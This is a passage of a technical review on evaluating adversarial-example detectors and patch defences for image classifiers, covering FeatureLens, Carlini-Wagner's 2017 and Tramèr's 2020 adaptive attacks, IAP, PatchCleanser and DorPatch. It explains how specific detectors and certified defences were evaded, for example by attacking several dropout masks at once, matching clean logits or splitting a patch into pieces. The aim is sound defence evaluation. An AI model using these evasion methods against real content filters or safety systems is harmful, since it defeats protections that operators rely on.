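Yang and colleagues report 16 such train/test pairings for each version of FeatureLens. Only 12 can pair different attacks, because there are four attacks in total. The published averages show that the other four pairings test on a mixed set of all four attacks, which includes the one used in training, although Yang and colleagues describe the training and test attacks as disjoint in all 16. The table gives average accuracy, calculated from their results, for FeatureLens and two older detectors. HSGL compares patterns of active neurons, and Attack as Detection measures how much an image must be perturbed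 to change its label.

| Detector | Tested on the training attack (%) | Average over the 16 pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens with an SVM | 98.1 | 96.9 |
| FeatureLens with XGBoost | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| FeatureLens with a two-layer network | 99.5 | 94.2 |
| HSGL | 98.5 | 84.9 |
| Attack as Detection | 90.7 | 83.8 |

FeatureLens performs much better than the older detectors. Yang and colleagues call XGBoost the best version overall, and it has the highest AUC. But the SVM is more accurate on the pairings, though it is the least accurate of the three on familiar attacks.

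FeatureLens's lowest result is 86.17% accuracy, for the two-layer network trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested on DAmageNet. Half of the test images were clean, so this accuracy could mean that the network detected 72% of the attacked images with no false positives, or all of them with 28% false positives. Yang and colleagues do not report which. The first is more likely, because the same network was 99.5% accurate on the attack it was trained on, so its false positive rate there was at most 1%. Its AUC on DAmageNet was 99.19%, and a detector with an AUC that high can usually reach about 95% accuracy with a suitable threshold. The network therefore probably gave most attacked images higher scores than clean ones, but its threshold, learned from one attack, was too high for the other.

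In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a newer kind of detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. It protects classifiers like CLIP, which label an image by comparing it with short descriptions. The detector compares the image with 70 prompts that are separate from the class names and cover broad subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, including how far they depart from those of clean images and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked.

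Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained this detector on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, using three datasets and three versions of the vision-language model. The AUC ranged from 90.13% to 99.81%. They also trained a separate detector on each attack, which makes it possible to calculate the cost of not having seen an attack before:

| Attack | Average AUC, trained on this attack (%) | Average AUC, trained on PGD (%) |
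|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the iterated gradient-sign attack, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks that includes variants of PGD. The flow attack is the least like PGD because it moves pixels instead of changing their values. It was the easiest attack to detect for a detector trained on it, but the hardest for a detector trained on PGD. An attack that looks easy to detect when the detector has been trained on it may therefore be a serious problem when it is new.

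These AUCs also make the detector look better than it is. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give detection rates at a 5% false positive rate only for PGD, the attack used in training. In one experiment, the full detector's AUC was only four points higher than a reduced version's (98.7% against 94.7%), but it caught 92.9% of the attacks, compared with 74.1%. A rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores reproduces both detection rates to within a point. It also suggests that, with an AUC of 92.8%, the detector would catch only about two thirds of the flow attacks at the same false positive rate.

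The loss is larger for patches. In Kumar and Agarwal's ImageNet-Patch tests, the best average accuracy fell from about 99% to 77% when the patch was unfamiliar. With photographs from COCO, another large image collection, it fell from 99.3% to 79.9%. Adding noise to the test images lowered the better detectors' accuracy by another five or six points.

Accuracy also depended on which patch the detector had learned from, ranging from 73% to 84% on unfamiliar ImageNet patches with the best combination of methods. As with FeatureLens, the most accurate method on familiar attacks was not the best on new ones. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, did best on familiar patches but was among the worst on unfamiliar ones, where a simpler classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent did best. Choosing a detector by its accuracy on familiar attacks may therefore mean choosing the one that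 has learned their peculiarities most closely.

Kumar and Agarwal count every patched image, whether or not the patch would fool a classifier, so their figures resemble the 83% in the counting example more than the 90%. On a recent transformer, which these patches almost never fool, nearly all the images in such a test would be failed attacks.

### A test set with attacks made without optimisation

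Every attack in these three studies is produced by optimisation, so a detector could score perfectly in every pairing by measuring some trace that optimisation leaves behind, and still miss every pasted photograph. Adding more gradient attacks doesn't help. Carlini and colleagues warn against applying many nearly identical attacks, such as PGD and the basic iterative method.

The checklist also includes score-based and decision-based attacks. These are good at exposing defences that only hide their gradients, but they still adjust the image step by step. Other suggestions include random noise, rotations, shifts and common kinds of image damage, which require no optimisation but don't add content from another picture.

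A set that tests both kinds of attack could look like this:

| Images | How the tester makes them | Reason to include them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image perturbations | PGD with restarts, and the Carlini-Wagner attack | Standard optimised attacks |
| Spatial changes | An optimised flow attack | Optimised, but with a different appearance |
| Noise-like patch | Every pixel optimised | Shows how the detector handles a standard patch |
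| Naturalistic patch | A generator's input optimised | Separates natural appearance from lack of optimisation |
| Real-image patch | A photograph selected by the undefended classifier's scores | An attack with no adjusted pixels |
| Fixed pattern | The tiled circles of the hybrid-image attack, with settings chosen beforehand | No optimisation, but an unnatural appearance |
| Harmless pasted object | A photograph that leaves the label correct | Shows whether the detector reacts to pasting itself |
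| Clean images | No change except the same resizing and saving | Gives the false positive rate |

The three kinds of patch and the harmless object should have the same size, shape and position. Otherwise a detector might miss the real-image patch only because it is smaller or closer to a corner. People who don't know the classifier's output should label the pasted images, so that the tester can separately report cases where the attacker's label is arguably correct.

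The harmless object is the control for the real-image patch. Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean images and 45% of successful real-image attacks. If it flags 6% of the harmless pasted objects, it is responding to something connected with the wrong label. If it flags 40% of them, it is mostly detecting the pasting itself. Such a detector may be good enough for a passport office, where nobody has a good reason to paste anything into a photograph, but it would be unusable on a website where people post collages and pictures with stickers. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that in some settings a system may reject adversarial examples but must still classify harmless noisy images correctly.

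It is better to use the same photograph for both attacks and controls than to choose harmless photographs at random, because those that fool a classifier may be brighter or more textured than average. For example, pasting a picture of a traffic light into 50 scenes might change the label of ten and leave the other 40 unchanged. The tester can then compare ten attacks with 40 controls that contain the same pasted pixels. The scenes still differ, so the tester should also record how often the detector flags each scene without the photograph.

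Testing with real-image patches also takes more attempts than testing with optimised ones, because so many of them fail. At a success rate of 20%, the tester has to attack 1,000 images to get 200 successes, and a detection rate of 50% measured on those 200 has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. At SNAFUE's rate between dissimilar classes, where few photographs worked on more than a handful of scenes, the tester would need many thousands of attempts. Most of those attempts would fail, so the tester could learn almost nothing about the attacks that work from a detection rate over all attempts.

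## What passing or failing such a test proves

Designers often claim that a defence stops every attack within some limit, for example that no patch of 5 by 5 pixels can fool a CIFAR-10 system. One successful patch refutes this claim, even if its maker had never heard of the defence. A test in which every patch fails proves much less. A patch contains 75 colour values with 256 possible settings each, so there are about 10<sup>180</sup> possible patches, and a large test tries perhaps ten thousand of them.

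Many designers claim that their defence detects a certain share of attacks, such as 95%. One successful attack doesn't refute such a claim, but a clearly lower detection rate does, provided that the attacks stay within the stated limit. If none of 200 attacks succeeds, the true success rate of attacks made in the same way is probably below 1.5%. But an attacker can choose a different method, which may succeed far more often. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

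### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their own attack on the undefended classifier and found six of the ten much less effective than their designers had believed. They then designed an attack for each detector and got past all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

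The designers had often run defence-unaware tests too, but with weaker attacks. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made by the fast gradient sign method and another simple attack. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. They found this detector very hard to train, and they had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the designers had not released the code. A rebuilt detector may be worse than the original, so the individual failures are somewhat uncertain evidence against the original defences.

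One detector passed on MNIST because of a peculiarity of the dataset. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. The last patterns contributed more to attacked digits than to clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST, so an attack that brightens them slightly is easy to spot. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

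The table compares the two kinds of attack on four of the detectors. The increases in perturbation size are relative to attacks on the undefended classifier.

| Detector | Defence-unaware attack | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples, MNIST | 98.5% detected | 100% success, perturbations 10% larger |
| Network reading the inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | Evaded the detector, perturbations 34% larger |
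| Density of activations, CIFAR-10 | 80% of attacked images looked more normal than their originals | Not needed |
| Variation under dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | 98% success, perturbations about five times larger |

The dropout detector runs the classifier 30 times with different neurons switched off at random, and flags an image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed with knowledge of the detector. The attack's loss relied on softmax scores, which made the gradients hard to use. They then attacked several fixed copies of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have concluded that the detector stops most attackers who know how it works.

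### Thirteen defences in 2020

In 2017 almost no designers tested their defences with attacks built with knowledge of the defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, one of them for speech recognition, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They got past every one, but the damage varied. One defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%, while another's fell from 55% to 37%, so the second kept some robustness.

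For one of the 13 defences, the designers had run only attacks made without knowledge of it. The defence compresses an image and reconstructs it before classification, to remove attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. The designers made attack images on the undefended classifier, passed them through the defence, and reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 pixels changed. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack against the compression step and the classifier together. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defence.

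Tramèr and colleagues treat similar results from unaware and aware attacks as a warning sign. Their example is a defence that blends each image with others and averages the classifier's outputs for the blends. Without the defence, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 42.5%. With it, the designers reported 63.4% under an unaware attack and about 57% under an aware one. An aware attack should usually lower accuracy much more than an unaware one, so the small gap suggested that the aware attack was weak.

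The designers had run several separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient computation, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The defence's apparent benefit was now 1.4 percentage points, down from 21 in the unaware test and about 14 in the designers' aware test. Similar results from unaware and aware tests are less suspicious if the unaware attack already succeeds on nearly every image, because there is then little room for a stronger attack to do better.

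An unaware attack built on a surrogate may also be too weak to refute a modest claim. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of, say, 40% accuracy under attack. Transfer attacks have since improved, although the high success rates in the large 2026 comparison were obtained with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

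Detectors still do much worse against attackers who know about them. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the classifier's labels, using attacks aimed at both networks as training data. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%, this detector missed 57% of the PGD attacks that fooled the classifier and were designed with knowledge of the detector. It missed a similar share from two other L-infinity attacks not used in its training. Simpler detectors did worse. But the same detector missed 96% when an informed attack was limited by Euclidean distance instead, so even a respectable result against informed attackers may not carry over to another kind of perturbation.

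### An inconspicuous patch against six defences

*IAP* reports a case in which patches made without access to the defences got past all six of those tested. The attack takes a photograph and chooses where to put the patch by dividing Grad-CAM's map of influential areas by an estimate of how easily people notice changes there. This favours places that matter to the classifier and have enough texture to hide a change. The patch starts as the photograph's own pixels, and the attack then minimises

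$$-w_1 \log P(\hat{y} \mid x') + w_2 \log P(y \mid x') + w_3 D(x, x')$$

The first term rewards the target label *ŷ* and the second penalises the true label *y*. *D* is the average change within the patch, weighted more heavily where people would notice it, and the three *w*'s balance the terms. Each update multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which changes its brightness but not its basic colour. For example, a reduction of 10% turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) into (0.54, 0.27, 0.27).

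The test ran a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with patches that covered 14% of each image and were designed to make the model label it "toaster". The table gives the percentage of images that received this label, first with no defence and then after each defence had processed them. LaVAN is another noise-like patch, GDPA makes partly transparent patches with a generator, and masked PGD changes each value inside the patch by at most 16/255.

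| Attack | None | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | DW | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 99.1 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| LaVAN | 100 | 50.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| GDPA | 93.7 | 67.1 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| Masked PGD | 97.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| IAP | 99.5 | 78.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 89.8 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

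Jedi looks for areas whose pixels are unusually unpredictable, and DW looks for areas that strongly influence the label. DIFFender and DiffPAD use diffusion models to find and repair the patch. SAC, the network trained to mark patches, stopped nearly all the older patches but none of the IAP patches.

The IAP attack is based on general knowledge of how patch defences work. Many patch detectors look for conspicuous, influential regions, and the attack is designed to make patches without this property. But its loss has no term for any detector, so it uses no details of the particular system it faces. Strictly speaking, this puts it between the defence-unaware and defence-aware categories.

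The IAP design made little difference against three of the defences, Jujutsu, DIFFender and DiffPAD. Masked PGD, which simply limits the size of the change, had success rates of 92% to 96% against them. It didn't need to be invisible to people, who spotted the masked PGD image 94.5% of the time in a study with 28 participants, compared with 4.2% for the IAP image. The IAP design made much more difference against SAC, where the best earlier patch had a success rate of 11.6%.

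These failures show that neither defence would protect this classifier from IAP patches, but they don't show that either fails at the task its designers set. SAC's designers built it for object detectors, and here it was protecting a classifier. Jujutsu's designers had universal patches in mind, whereas the IAP attack optimises a new patch for each image, which may well fail when Jujutsu moves it to another picture.

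### The dispute over testing with unaware attackers

Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak opponent. They now regret not saying so clearly, and ask other researchers not to cite their work to justify the practice.

The objection rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The random key in Wang and colleagues' spatial-frequency detector is meant to be such a secret. The existence of a detector does not qualify, because an attacker can infer it from rejected images.

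Other researchers still use the test. Meng and colleagues made it one of four threat models for *ATHENA*, their defence built from many transformations. Against zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, the defence reduced the error rate by 8% to 96% compared with the undefended model. Against better-informed attackers, the reduction was only 10% to 20%, and there was none for the weakest perturbations. If they had published only the zero-knowledge results, readers could not have seen how much of the benefit disappears when attackers know more.

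An attacker who doesn't know about the defence is arguably also more realistic. Someone who prints a sticker from the internet may have no idea what system will photograph it. The people who hid pornographic pictures from content filters by inserting small images probably hadn't read any papers on detectors. A defence that stops most such people is useful to whoever runs the filter, even if an expert could get past it.

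People who try pictures on a live filter until one passes are learning from its responses, so a test that uses images prepared in advance underestimates them. Experts can also share what they find. Suppose a defence stops 90% of attackers who don't know about it and none of those who do. If 5% of attackers know about it, it stops about 86% of all attackers. If one of them publishes a tool and the share rises to 50%, the defence stops 45%. A defence-unaware test measures the 90% but not the share of attackers who know about the defence, which determines how useful the defence will be.

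Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a defence should shape its evaluation, so a spam filter whose model attackers can't access needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. Tramèr and colleagues recommend running the unaware test as a sanity check and putting the results in an appendix. That advice seems about right for a paper that claims robustness. A company that wants to know how many ready-made attacks its filter stops can use the unaware test to measure that directly, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence about determined attackers.

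### When an attack without optimisation finds more

A defence-unaware test can reveal failures that a defence-aware attack misses. A perfect aware attack would find every image that an unaware one finds, but real aware attacks are searches, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength. Suppose patches optimised against a detector succeed on 10% of images, while pasted photographs of the same size succeed without being flagged on 18%. The aware attacker could have used those photographs as patches, so the aware attack was weak and the detector's true failure rate is at least 18%.

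One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined combined three networks with random sampling, and standard gradient attacks had made little progress against it. They repeatedly added random noise to MNIST images, and after a few thousand attempts accuracy was below 50%. The noise mattered little, because the system misclassified even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. With an error rate of 10%, an attacker who submits the same picture 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

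This attack needed no optimisation, but the attacker had to see the defended system's outputs to know when it had succeeded. A tester who submitted each noisy image only once would still have noticed the unexplained errors. The example supports including unoptimised attacks in a test, but it is weak evidence that pasted photographs will reveal flaws missed by attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

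A photograph that gets past the detector can also improve an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a group of networks that vote on the label, Tramèr and colleagues first used PGD, which reduced accuracy to 7%. They then added an attack that starts from an image the system misclassifies and moves it towards the clean one. Repeating this attack reduced accuracy to zero. A tester could likewise start from a pasted photograph that passed the detector and adjust its pixels to make it work on more scenes.

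An attacker who knows the defence can optimise an image to imitate an ordinary photograph's effect on the network. One detector in the 2020 study measured how much the logits change when noise is added to an image. It could detect PGD images because the network was unusually confident about them, and Carlini-Wagner images because they were unusually close to a change of label. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean picture from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched the clean picture's. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71%, but the detector caught only 17% of these images, and none after the attack also took the noise into account. A pasted photograph might produce ordinary logits without this optimisation, but the attacker would be relying on luck.

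Photographs make a test better at finding failures when its attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence. They do little to make a pass stronger evidence that the defence works, because most of them don't fool even an undefended classifier.

### A guarantee that covers every patch of a given size

Certified defences avoid part of this dispute by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed on certain images. Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published a well-known one, PatchCleanser, in 2022. Like the Minority Reports Defense, it hides parts of the image and compares the resulting labels, but it uses two rounds of masks to recover the correct label.

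The defender first fixes the largest patch to protect against, then chooses masks so that at least one covers the patch completely wherever it is. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough, in six rows of six. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
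2. Otherwise, note the most common label and take each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify again. If every result agrees with the label this mask gave in the first round, return that label.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the most common label from the first round.

The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks before an attack. With 36 masks, this means checking 666 versions of the image: 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different ones. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the masks covers it completely. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean image, so the classifier returns the correct label. The first-round masks therefore can't all produce the same wrong label.

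If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the second round, because adding any other mask still gives the correct label. A wrong minority label can't pass, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is the most common one, every wrong label fails the second round for the same reason, and step 3 returns the correct label.

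This argument holds whatever the patch looks like, whether it is optimised noise, a generated flower or a piece of a holiday photograph, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. If a patch succeeds on a certified image in a test, either the patch exceeds the limit or the code has a bug.

The guarantee covers only some images, however. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of the image. About 22% of the images were therefore correctly classified but had no guarantee, and a test with actual attacks is still useful for these.

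The size limit also excludes many of the attacks described so far. The fixed patches in ImageNet-Patch cover about 5% of the image, the IAP patches 14%, and SNAFUE's photographs 15%. The defender can use larger masks, but with 36 masks, each must be 107 pixels wide to protect against an IAP-sized patch. Two of these can hide 46% of the image, and the classifier has to classify it from what remains.

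### Patches in several pieces

DorPatch, which Chaoxiang He and colleagues presented in 2024, gets past PatchCleanser by spreading the patch over several parts of the image. Four 16 by 16 squares have the same area as one 32 by 32 patch, 2% of the image, but if they are in the four corners, no 64 by 64 mask can cover more than one of them. PatchCleanser's proof requires a single mask that removes the whole attack, so it doesn't apply to the four squares.

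The attack optimises both the content and the position of the patch. One penalty removes changes from whole blocks of the image, leaving them in a limited number of areas, and another spreads those areas out. During optimisation, the attack also hides random parts of the image so that the remaining pieces are optimised to produce the wrong label without the hidden ones. A further term keeps the pieces inconspicuous.

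DorPatch can make PatchCleanser certify a wrong label. If the pieces of its patch still fool the classifier under every pair of masks, all 666 masked versions of the image get the same wrong label, and the image passes the check. The certificate is then technically correct, because no additional patch within the size limit could change that label. But the check assumes that the original image is clean, which a deployed system cannot verify.

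PatchCleanser's theorem covers one patch of a stated size, so a successful attack with four patches doesn't refute it. Such an attack still matters to anyone who relies on the certificate, because an attacker who can put one sticker on an object can usually put on four.
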